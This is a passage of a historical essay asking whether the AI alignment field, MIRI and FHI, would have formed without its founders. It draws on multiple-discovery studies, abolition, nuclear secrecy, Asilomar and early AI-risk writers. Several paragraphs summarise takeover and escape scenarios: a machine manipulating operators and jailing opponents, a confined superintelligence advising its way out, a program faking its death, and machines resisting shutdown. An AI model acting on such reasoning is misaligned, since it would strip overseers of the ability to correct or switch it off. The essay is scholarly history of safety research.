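A better way to estimate the frequency of multiples is to start with ordinary research projects and count how many had rivals. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had happened on their current project. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got a similar figure from structural biology, where researchers deposit their models in a shared database before publication. They found that two or more teams had independently worked on the same protein for 2.9 percent of proteins. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first were much rarer, at around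 0.02 percent of successful applications.

If the chance that somebody else publishes a missing idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent, and the median wait is roughly 23 to 34 years. Clancy stresses that the calculation assumes a constant rate, which may be wrong, since an idea can become easier to find as the knowledge around it grows.

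It also treats all ideas alike, but researchers don't choose topics at random. Hill and Stein predicted each protein's importance from information available beforehand, and found that the promising proteins attracted far more teams. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year, the probability that it stays undiscovered for twenty years drops to 12 percent, and the median wait falls to between six and seven years.

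Commercial value appears to have a similar effect. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley draws on several surveys of hundreds of major technologies and reports that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at about the same time. He cites changes in market demand and cheaper materials as reasons several teams start work at once. The exceptions often came from a laboratory accident or error, which a rival could hardly have planned to repeat.

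Political barriers offer another test because they keep researchers from learning what others have found. During the First World War, the topics of scientific papers from the two sides drifted further apart each year. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. Still, the collapse of the Soviet Union didn't obviously transform the quality of mathematics, and Clancy suggests that both sides may have found the most important ideas independently. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes obvious only afterwards. AI alignment in 2000 looks more like one of these than like a promising protein, since very few scientists then expected it to matter within their careers.

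### When a leading scientist dies

Scientists' deaths allow a more direct test, because their timing has little to do with the state of the scientists' fields. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active. They used the similarity of papers in PubMed to define the small subfields around each scientist's work, then compared these subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists had survived.

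After a star scientist died, former collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more, and within about five years they had made up for the collaborators' decline. Many were newcomers from other fields, who drew on different earlier research and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. The dominant scientist had apparently discouraged them from entering, so it can be impossible to see who would replace someone while that person is still in the field.

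The work of a star's collaborators was harder to replace. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

Both studies concern established fields with grants, journals and a supply of trained people. Removing a leader from such a field is a much milder change than removing the only organization working on a problem. Still, the 2019 study gives some reason to doubt that a field would stop without its founders, and to expect that it would take a different direction.

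### Abolition, nuclear secrecy and recombinant DNA

Independent discoveries of an idea may not be enough to establish a cause, because a cause needs people to raise money, recruit supporters and persuade those in power, while a discovery only needs someone to make it and others to accept it.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was much less inevitable than most people suppose. He relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) examines why a British movement arose in the 1780s, after many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without organizing against it. Brown attributes the movement largely to the American Revolution, which set off arguments about liberty and hypocrisy and made opposition to the slave trade a way to earn moral prestige.

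Quakers did much of the early work against the British slave trade. They petitioned Parliament in 1783, and nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee of 1787 were Quakers. Thomas Clarkson travelled the country collecting evidence for the committee, and William Wilberforce led the campaign in Parliament. Britain banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire.

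Some of these people had plausible substitutes. The Quaker petition came two years before Clarkson took up the subject, so his absence might have delayed the campaign by only a few years. A substitute for the Quaker network is much harder to name. The Netherlands was also a rich commercial country, but it had only a weak abolitionist movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. Without the British campaign, the delay would probably have been longer than thirty years, since British pressure and example influenced other countries. MacAskill thinks slavery might even have survived into a technologically advanced age.

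Other historians would estimate a shorter delay. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that economic change had undermined the slave system, although later work has found that it was still profitable when Britain acted. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, most successfully in what became Haiti, where their revolt led France to abolish slavery in 1794. Napoleon restored it in other colonies eight years later, which suggests that even a victory that large could be reversed.

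The physicist Leó Szilárd saw the danger of an atomic bomb shortly before many others did. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before chemists in Berlin discovered fission, and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After the chemists' discovery, he asked physicists in the United States and France to stop publishing research that could help somebody build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in March and April 1939 it published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible. This alerted scientists in several countries, including Germany.

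In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that persuaded American journals to hold back sensitive papers, so organized secrecy might have begun at almost the same time even if Szilárd had done nothing. He may still have made an important difference in the months before the committee started work, when he pressed Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. German physicists later got a misleading result for graphite and chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project. A delay of a few months can matter a great deal in a race, though it would be trivial for most causes.

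Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, had more than one source from the beginning. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack phoned Paul Berg at Stanford to object to a planned experiment that would have put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria found in the human gut. Berg postponed it. Two years later, scientists at a conference heard about a simple new method for joining DNA and voted to have the conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, write to the National Academy of Sciences about the risks. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee called in 1974 for a voluntary pause in some experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on the conditions for resuming the experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year.

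Berg mattered because he could organize the meeting and had the standing to persuade colleagues, but Singer and several others could probably have done the same. The method was spreading quickly, and anyone in the field could see what it allowed. Without Berg, a delay of a year or two seems more likely than a decade. The form of the response might have depended more on who acted first. The organizers confined the meeting mainly to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering humans. If politicians had acted first, the rules could have been broader or harsher. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of this research at Harvard and MIT, although publicity from Asilomar had helped make that possible.

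In 2015 MIRI published Katja Grace's studies of Szilárd and Asilomar as examples of early action against a technological risk.

### How young fields grow

All three cases are famous, so they have the same selection problem as lists of discoveries. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before joining the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked at a more varied group in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), including bioethics, American geriatrics, environmentalism, neoliberal economics, the conservative legal movement, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

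Muehlhauser found that the obvious methods often work. Funders who want an academic field can pay for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and those who want an advocacy movement can pay for student clubs and local meetings. This suggests that the methods of MIRI and FHI were not hard to think of, and that another group with money and commitment could have used them. But the fields he studied differed greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events. Neoliberal economists, for example, had spent decades building a network before the economic troubles of the 1970s made governments more willing to listen.

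Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology show that early advocates can also do harm. Their supporters won popular attention before they had much technical work to show. This annoyed scientists in neighbouring disciplines, who then kept their distance. A strange idea could therefore gain acceptance sooner without a small organization promoting it. The study relied mainly on existing histories and covered only a handful of fields, so it can't show how often this happens.

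### When a replacement is likely

Someone else is most likely to make a discovery when many people are already close to the idea and something visible prompts them to act. Biologists who learned of the new DNA method in 1973 knew enough to see the danger, and their colleagues saw it too. Commercial need also helps, because companies will pay several teams to work on the same problem without anyone having to persuade them.

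Someone else is much less likely to step in when the idea seems unimportant beforehand, the benefits go mainly to people who can't pay or vote, and action requires an unusual group to organize for years. British abolitionism had all these features at the start, and widespread private disapproval of slavery had not produced a movement. The odds can also change quickly. Hardly anyone could have replaced Szilárd in 1933, but by 1940 other physicists were doing similar work.

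## Were the ideas already in print before 2000, and why did no field form around them?

The usual argument for working on AI alignment makes five claims: machines may come to surpass people, the change may be fast, the machines' goals may differ from what their makers meant, switching them off may fail, and work on the problem should therefore start well before such machines exist. The British statistician I. J. Good had published all five by 1970, thirty years before MIRI opened. He had also asked for an organization to study the problem. Nobody founded one until the end of the century, though several well-known scientists repeated parts of the warning in the meantime.

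### Machines that outgrow their makers

The English novelist Samuel Butler raised the first worry in 1863. Muehlhauser's timeline of early writing on AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes his prediction that "we shall find ourselves the inferior race". Butler thought this would take ages, but he proposed destroying every machine immediately. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant the proposal.

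Alan Turing expected a faster change. He said in 1951 that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his remarks from that year, that even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Turing didn't ask whether a clever machine would let people turn it off.

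Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, wrote a research report for IBM called *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He reasoned that the change might be fast because a good enough machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion". He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

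In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good suggested that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably match a human baby, and for a little more, the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also argued that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, in reply to people who thought machines could have none because they feel no pleasure or pain. His ideas about control were much less developed. He wanted a single machine under the United Nations, and thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably decide to join together.

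Later writers most often quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a book extract on Gizmodo, James Barrat complains that writers almost always leave out that condition, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good saw the danger in 1965 but still wanted the machine built soon. According to Barrat, he later thought that "survival" should have been "extinction".

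### Getting the purpose right

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the first careful account of how a machine's goals could go wrong. He delivered it as a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He started from a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The programmer might eventually work out how it won, but only long after the game was over.

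Wiener thought the same delay would be dangerous outside games. If somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules of the game didn't match what the country really wanted. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also doubted that an off switch would be enough, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He attributed this to people being too slow and knowing too little, and didn't suggest that the machine would protect itself.

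This was a modern statement of the alignment problem by a famous scientist, published in one of the world's most widely read scientific journals forty years before MIRI. Within months, Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions. No research on the problem followed their exchange.

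Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote about the subject in 1984 in an afterword to a novella by Vernor Vinge. He warned that people who let a servant decide how to carry out their wishes risk accidents, and that stating the wishes more clearly isn't enough to prevent them, because the wishes themselves are ambiguous. He thought the greatest danger lay in goal-seeking programs designed to increase their own power. "The slightest accident of careless design" could lead such programs to put their own goals first.

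Ten years later two computer scientists at the University of Washington tried to turn a small part of this worry into engineering. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a software agent with orders to bring disk use below 90 percent. It obeys by deleting irreplaceable files. Their proposed fix gives the agent's planning program two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule protects a condition C throughout the plan. If W₀ is the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ its state after step j, the plan is safe when, for every step j and every object x that C could apply to:

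if C(x) is true in W₀, then C(x) is true in Wⱼ

A "restore" rule is weaker. The agent may break the condition while it works, for example by uncompressing a file to read it, but must restore the condition by the end unless its orders make that impossible.

The planner tests each action against the dont-disturb rules before adding it to a plan. If deleting a file would break a rule that protects files with no backup, the agent can back up the file first or look for another way to free space. If no safe plan exists, it rejects the order. This works only in a simplified world where the agent has all the relevant information and only its own actions change anything. Somebody must also list in advance what deserves protection, the difficulty Wiener and Minsky had described.

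Weld and Etzioni subtitled their paper "a call to arms". Their motive was practical, since they expected society to reject autonomous agents that nobody could make safe. They had standing, grants from the National Science Foundation and the US Navy's research office, and a problem that their colleagues could work on. If mainstream AI researchers were going to start the field without help from futurists, this paper looks like where they would have begun. But Weld and Etzioni never mentioned extinction or machines smarter than people, and Oren Etzioni later became a prominent critic of such fears. One career is limited evidence, but it suggests that a researcher could work for years on software agents that misbehave without arriving at MIRI's concerns.

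### Good's proposed association

Good (1970) made the request for an organization in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Much of the paper is about other things. Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, listed future uses for them, and proposed a "press-button peace" based on computerized cooperation between countries. He also repeated his prediction of an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades.

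He argued that although the chance of having the machine soon might be small, its effects would be so enormous that "it is not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped that people would have discussed the implications and safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and wanted an association set up for the purpose. Donors to MIRI and FHI later found much the same argument for starting early persuasive.

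In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good also explained why cutting the power might fail. People take the machine's advice, including on who should operate it. It recommends paying the operators well and picking older men, who won't worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents mocked as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Until the last stage, the machine doesn't need to force anyone, and each piece of advice could seem reasonable at the time. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

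But he didn't explain why the machine would resist being switched off. The later answer was that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, can't make them once it is off. The earliest case of this reasoning in Muehlhauser's timeline comes from a novel, Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program learns to protect itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death. People at MIRI and FHI helped to state the point as a general argument, which was one of their more important contributions.

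In 2012 a researcher on LessWrong remarked that a forthcoming article, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", would be the first to cite Good's 1970 paper for its discussion of machine superintelligence. The paper's brief fame had come from details Good let slip about his secret wartime work. The remark is probably close to the truth. In 1993 Vinge quoted Good's 1965 paper instead, and Yudkowsky cited neither paper in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. The likeliest exception is "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974) by the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz. He warned that an ultraintelligent machine might "render the human race redundant", in wording so close to the opening of Good's 1965 paper that he must have known Good's work. It is less clear whether he also cited the 1970 paper, but a single citation in 42 years would still be very little attention.

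MIRI's founders almost certainly rediscovered the idea of an institute rather than getting it from Good. After going through the old literature in 2012, Muehlhauser reported that he had found no good idea there that he hadn't already met elsewhere. Some of those ideas had reached him through later writers, but others were in papers that nobody was citing, so people had evidently worked those out again too.

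The timeline is biased, because Muehlhauser was running MIRI when he compiled it and was looking for passages that resembled what MIRI believed. One reader accused him of cherry-picking and ignoring sceptics. He replied by asking who had criticized these ideas before 1993. That is a fair question, but the lack of critics may only mean that few people thought the ideas worth criticizing.

The early writers were also less independent of one another than they may appear. Good had worked with Turing, Vinge quoted Good, and Minsky wrote about Vinge's fiction. Wiener defended Butler's prediction against people who had dismissed it. Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. The ideas had perhaps three or four separate starting points, which is still enough to make it very unlikely that they depended on any one person.

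### Warnings that gave nobody a job

Nobody built on these ideas, in large part because the writers' conclusions left safety researchers with nothing to do.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence". But he wanted to rush ahead with building them, because he thought that a virus, an asteroid or the dying sun would destroy humanity sooner or later, and that only a more capable culture could hope to survive such things.

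Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, came closest to the later view of the danger. Vinge was a novelist as well as a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University, and he gave the paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, followed by "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He didn't think people could keep such a machine confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, who over the years could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. He also didn't think building rules into the machine's mind would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous models.

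Vinge argued that people could neither prevent nor confine the machines, though he still thought they could influence how events began. But his practical proposals were mostly for using computers to enhance human intelligence, such as better interfaces, software for group work, and chess tournaments for teams of people and machines. A student convinced by the essay in 1993 would have found several projects to work on, but none of them was about giving machines safe goals.

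Bill Joy, chief scientist of the major computer company Sun Microsystems, had the largest audience. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) appeared in the April issue of *Wired*. Joy wrote about the danger from robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together, and dated his unease to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Markoff (2000) reported on the 20,000-word essay before it went on sale, describing it as a challenge to scientists and engineers to rethink their ethical standards and step back from work that might threaten the species. Joy called stepping back from such work relinquishment. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and refuse to do harmful work.

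People argued about Joy's essay for years, but no research organization came out of it. Relinquishment meant stopping work, so a reader who agreed with Joy could sign a pledge or change jobs but had no new research to take up. His three technologies also belonged to separate professions with separate funders. And many readers thought the plan was hopeless. The legal scholar John McGinnis, for instance, argued that governments couldn't verify a ban on advanced AI, because the work is easy to hide and has many legitimate uses. Brown and Duguid objected to the forecast itself, accusing Joy of following the technology while ignoring how societies respond to it. They recalled the 1950s, when optimists predicted a nuclear plant in every home and pessimists predicted an apocalypse.

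This explanation is incomplete. Bans need inspectors, and campaigns against nuclear weapons have supported research institutes for decades. Somebody with Joy's fame and money could have started one for AI, but he didn't. When he left Sun in 2003 after 21 years, he told an interviewer in Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, "I try to work on things that won't happen unless I do them." An institute on AI risk would have been a good candidate in early 2000, but not by 2003, because Yudkowsky had founded one three months after Joy's essay came out.

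The early writers' predicted dates also made the idea less credible. Good predicted 1978, then hoped for safeguards by 1980. AI research went through long slumps in the 1970s and 1980s, and even Vinge acknowledged the complaint that enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines for thirty years. The theme also had an awkward reputation. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune*'s business readers that the computer was giving new life to an age-old fear, and grouped it with Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Good noted in 1965 that people seldom raised the intelligence explosion outside science fiction. A young academic who took it up would have risked a career on a problem with no grants, no capable machines to experiment on and a slightly ridiculous image.

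### Wei Dai's puzzle

The computer engineer Wei Dai has asked why "a bunch of kids/students" had to found the field. Yudkowsky was 20 when he started MIRI, and Bostrom was a doctoral student when he became interested. Vinge's 1993 essay had already set out most of the themes, yet no one with credentials and connections acted on it. Vinge was a professor of computer science, but as far as Dai knows he never joined the early mailing lists or had contact with anyone in AI safety. Dai thinks this suggests that founding the field took a very rare combination of circumstances.

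Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, didn't find it surprising that no field formed before 2000. He thinks young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older researchers have absorbed the existing ways of thinking and have more to lose. He also thought the seven years from 1993 to 2000 weren't a particularly long gap.

Dai answered that cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory were counterexamples because all had established founders. But these fields seem to have been founded by a mix of established researchers and newcomers. John von Neumann was already eminent when he helped create game theory, but Turing was in his early twenties when he defined his abstract computing machine, and Ralph Merkle began his work on public-key cryptography as an undergraduate. Gregory Chaitin was very young when he became one of the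 three independent inventors of algorithmic information theory, while another, Andrey Kolmogorov, was among the leading mathematicians in the Soviet Union. Dai also conceded that the fields were narrow and mathematical at the start, so an established researcher could enter them without looking foolish. Ngo's explanation fits AI alignment better than it fits fields in general.

Which view is right affects how likely it is that someone else would have done what Yudkowsky and Bostrom did. If it took a person with an established reputation, a replacement looks unlikely, since Wiener, Good, Minsky, Moravec, Vinge and Joy all saw a danger and none of them started a field or organization to address it. If bright young outsiders could have done it, there were many more candidates, and most of them were too young to have been reading about the subject for long by 2000.

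Dai was one of those candidates. He read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* in 1994, as a first-year student, and began to worry about a future AI takeover. But he assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on it, and went into cryptography instead. If other people could have taken MIRI's place, we would expect to find cases like his, in which someone with the ability and the concern held back, years before MIRI existed, because the work seemed bound to attract others. He might have reconsidered if he had noticed in 2003 that nobody was doing it, but he might equally have kept assuming that somebody was.

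### What thirty empty years imply

A simple model shows how much the delay can tell us. Suppose that organizations devoted to the problem appear at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance that at least one appears within t years is then:

1 − e^(−λt)

Counting from Good's 1970 proposal, there was one founding in 30 years, which suggests a rate of 1/30 a year. That is slightly higher than the rate at which surveys suggest someone else would publish an ordinary missing idea. At that rate, if MIRI and FHI had never existed, the chance that somebody else would have founded a substitute between 2000 and 2014, just before the subject won over established researchers, is 1 − e^(−14/30), or 37 percent. But FHI opened only five years after MIRI, and if the true rate was one founding every five years, the chance is 94 percent.

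| Assumed rate of foundings | Chance of no founding in 30 years from 1970 | Chance of a substitute, 2000–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| One per 30 years | 37% | 37% |
| One per 10 years | 5% | 75% |
| One per 5 years | 0.2% | 94% |
| Doubling every 10 years, averaging one per 30 years before 2000 | 37% | 85% |

The middle column shows that if the rate had been one founding per five years all along, the chance of thirty years without one would have been about one in 400. Anyone who believes a substitute was nearly certain after 2000 must therefore believe the rate had risen by then. The same arithmetic supports Ngo on the shorter gap. At one founding per five years, there is a 25 percent chance of seven years without one. The wait after Vinge's essay therefore proves very little, and much less than the longer wait after Good's paper.

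The rate almost certainly did rise. In 1970 computers were rare and could do little that looked intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, published a popular book predicting that machines would threaten humanity within decades. The internet helped enthusiasts find one another, and the technology boom made some of them rich enough to fund the work. After 2012 neural networks improved rapidly, which gave many more people a reason to worry, including the AI textbook author Stuart Russell. The last row of the table uses an invented growth rate, but it shows how strongly the result depends on growth. The average rate before 2000 is the same as in the first row, but the chance of a substitute is 85 percent instead of 37 percent.

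In two other ways, the table overstates the chance that the cause would have been recognized on schedule. A substitute founded in 2013 would have had little time to do what MIRI and FHI had done by 2014. The table also assumes that a substitute would have studied how to control advanced AI, but the nearest academic movement of those years, machine ethics, mostly studied how to make less powerful machines behave morally and had little contact with people who worried about extinction.

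The count of foundings is debatable, because some people might accept the Extropy Institute as the association Good wanted. This Californian group, founded in the early 1990s, promoted life extension and other ambitious technologies. Counting it would double the estimated rate and raise the 37 percent to 61 percent. But it seems a poor fit, because its members discussed AI among many other topics and mostly looked forward to it.

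### One mailing list, two founders

A worse problem with the five-year rate is that MIRI and FHI were not independent events. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both came from the Extropians mailing list, which the same circle of enthusiasts had launched in 1991. Bostrom joined in 1995 and learned there about AI, cryonics and copying brains into computers. Yudkowsky participated heavily as a teenager in the mid-1990s. Other posters included the economist Robin Hanson; Anders Sandberg, later of FHI; and Peter Thiel, who later donated to MIRI.

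The list directly shaped Yudkowsky's work. In 1998 Hanson invited him and 33 others to comment on Vinge's essay, and the discussion continued on the list. Yudkowsky thought another participant, Max More, had underestimated how different an AI would be from people. That disagreement led him to start the long document on designing a superhuman AI that he published in 2000. In May of that year, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, he talked with Brian and Sabine Atkins about setting up an organization.

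The two founders' agreement is weak evidence of multiple discovery, because they had read the same authors and argued with the same people. It mainly shows that the list was persuasive. It is also hard to establish who thought of what, because the list's early discussions were private and the public archive begins only in the second half of the 1990s.

The Extropians' mailing list, however, makes it more likely that alignment would have become a recognized cause without MIRI and FHI. Hundreds of the list's discussions would still have taken place, with Vinge's essay in circulation and several future donors and researchers reading. A community that produced two founders in five years could probably have produced a third. Good had no such community in 1970. He published his proposal in an environmental journal, and no one has found a reply to it.

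By 2000 conditions had improved enough that it seems more likely than not, perhaps 55 to 80 percent, that a substitute organization would have formed before 2014. Most of that probability comes from the second half of the period, when machines were visibly getting better. Before then, most of the plausible founders already knew Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

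## Could either institution have done the work without the other?

In March 2012 MIRI's director could name only one other major research institute that worked largely on existential risk, and it was FHI. By then the two shared advisers, authors, a blog and many ideas, so it is often hard to say which of them did a particular piece of work. Their history from 2000 to 2014 suggests that either could mostly have developed the ideas without the other, but that getting people to listen mostly depended on both.

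### What each of them supplied

MIRI paid Yudkowsky to think about superhuman AI full time, and for years it did little else. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he designed a machine whose main goal would be to become friendlier. According to Burden et al., the machine would use Bayesian methods to keep revising its notion of friendliness as it gained experience. In 2004 he asked which values to give such a machine. His answer, "coherent extrapolated volition", was that it should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, but only where their wishes would agree. He didn't settle how much agreement would be enough, and he meant the idea as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint.

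MIRI also built an audience outside universities, through the Singularity Summits from 2006 and LessWrong from 2009. FHI was based at Oxford and published the kind of work universities expect, including 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, according to Sandberg. But its first major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of human enhancement.

In 2011 Sotala, a LessWrong contributor who was deciding where to donate, compared the two institutions in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, the source of the figures below. SIAI is the abbreviation of MIRI's former name.

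| 2008–2010 | MIRI | FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 15 papers | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters |
| Citations by September 2011 | 1 | 59 for the journal articles |
| Audience | Over a million visitors to LessWrong | 95 invited talks, about 100 media appearances |
| Income | $426,000 (2008), $628,000 (2009) | About $711,000 (year to autumn 2009) |

Each institution had about three full-time staff, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Sotala found FHI's record more impressive overall, though less focused on AI. A single article on cognitive enhancement received 39 of FHI's 59 citations, and the next most cited, on estimating very small risks, had five. FHI's academic readers were therefore mostly reading about subjects other than AI, while MIRI's work on AI had almost no academic readers.

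Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, replied that the institutions complemented each other. FHI could give the subject credibility and publish with Oxford University Press. MIRI was free to do strange things that worked, such as recruiting readers through Yudkowsky's very popular Harry Potter fan fiction. Muehlhauser had an obvious interest in telling donors that both were needed, but the figures support him.

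### James Martin's gift

FHI owed its existence to one donor and some luck. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when he met James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. The philosopher Julian Savulescu later told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a dinner for major donors. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift it had ever received. By 2012, £1.3 million had reached FHI, less than 2 percent of that sum.

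The dinner probably mattered less than it sounds, since the two men had already met, and Ough says the details are hazy. The more important luck was that a man with Martin's interests chose to give his money to the university where Bostrom already worked. Sandberg writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated". The Martin School provided about 60 percent of FHI's money up to 2016, and Martin spoke up for the institute when he visited Oxford.

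Without Martin, Bostrom could probably still have led a small group on human enhancement, because ordinary funders would pay for that. He might have done so at the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which worked in Savulescu's field of practical ethics, opened in 2003 and shared offices with FHI for years. It is much harder to name anyone who would have paid him to study human extinction in 2005. MIRI shared the interest but depended on small donations. Neither Ough nor Sandberg connects MIRI with Martin's decision, so FHI would very likely have opened when it did even if MIRI had never existed.

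### Shared people and outlets

Bostrom became an adviser to MIRI in 2004, before FHI existed. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. One chapter covered biases in judging large risks, and the other, on AI, became Yudkowsky's standard statement of the problem. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on the subject that year. He had no university post or degree, and would have had trouble getting into such a book without an academic editor who already took him seriously.

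In November 2006 FHI started a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily on reasoning, decision-making and AI, producing about a million words that readers call the Sequences and that became the initial content of LessWrong. Both institutions claimed credit for LessWrong, but Sotala gave it all to MIRI because FHI's contribution was unclear. One reader answered that FHI had supplied mainly an endorsement, a link and the writing of the economist Robin Hanson, an unpaid research associate. Yudkowsky could have written his essays elsewhere, and had been running his own mailing list since 2000. Hanson was harder to replace, because he was a professor who disagreed with Yudkowsky in detail. In late 2008 they debated on the blog whether AI would improve itself suddenly or gradually, and MIRI later published the debate as a book.

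The two institutions also collaborated on other work. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" together, a survey that Bostrom describes as covering both the safety of people and the moral status of machines. MIRI published *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a popular book by Stuart Armstrong of FHI.

Three MIRI researchers, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, wrote the 2015 paper "Corrigibility" with Armstrong. They wanted a machine that would let people switch it off. If its designers make it value being switched off too little, it will resist, and if they make it value this too much, it will do something that forces people to switch it off. Armstrong had suggested in a 2010 FHI report that designers might make a machine indifferent to such events. But, as Burden et al. explain, an indifferent machine has a reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown in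 all but the best outcomes. MIRI's staff would probably have reached the problem without FHI, since Yudkowsky had thought for years about machines that resist correction, but Armstrong gave them a specific proposal to examine.

### Whose ideas are in *Superintelligence*?

Bostrom's 2014 book is FHI's best claim to have been decisive, and people have argued about how much of it came from MIRI. One online critic called it "Eliezer with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added". Before it was published, Carl Shulman, who worked with both institutions, told potential donors that it summarized the work of people around MIRI. In 2012 Muehlhauser expected the book to organize a decade of work from both institutions and add new insights.

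Outsiders have noticed the debts too. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) wrote that the book was not meant to be deeply original, and that its contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life. A reader's *Book Review* (2026) criticizes the book for relying so heavily on individuals such as Yudkowsky that it crowds out other thinkers.

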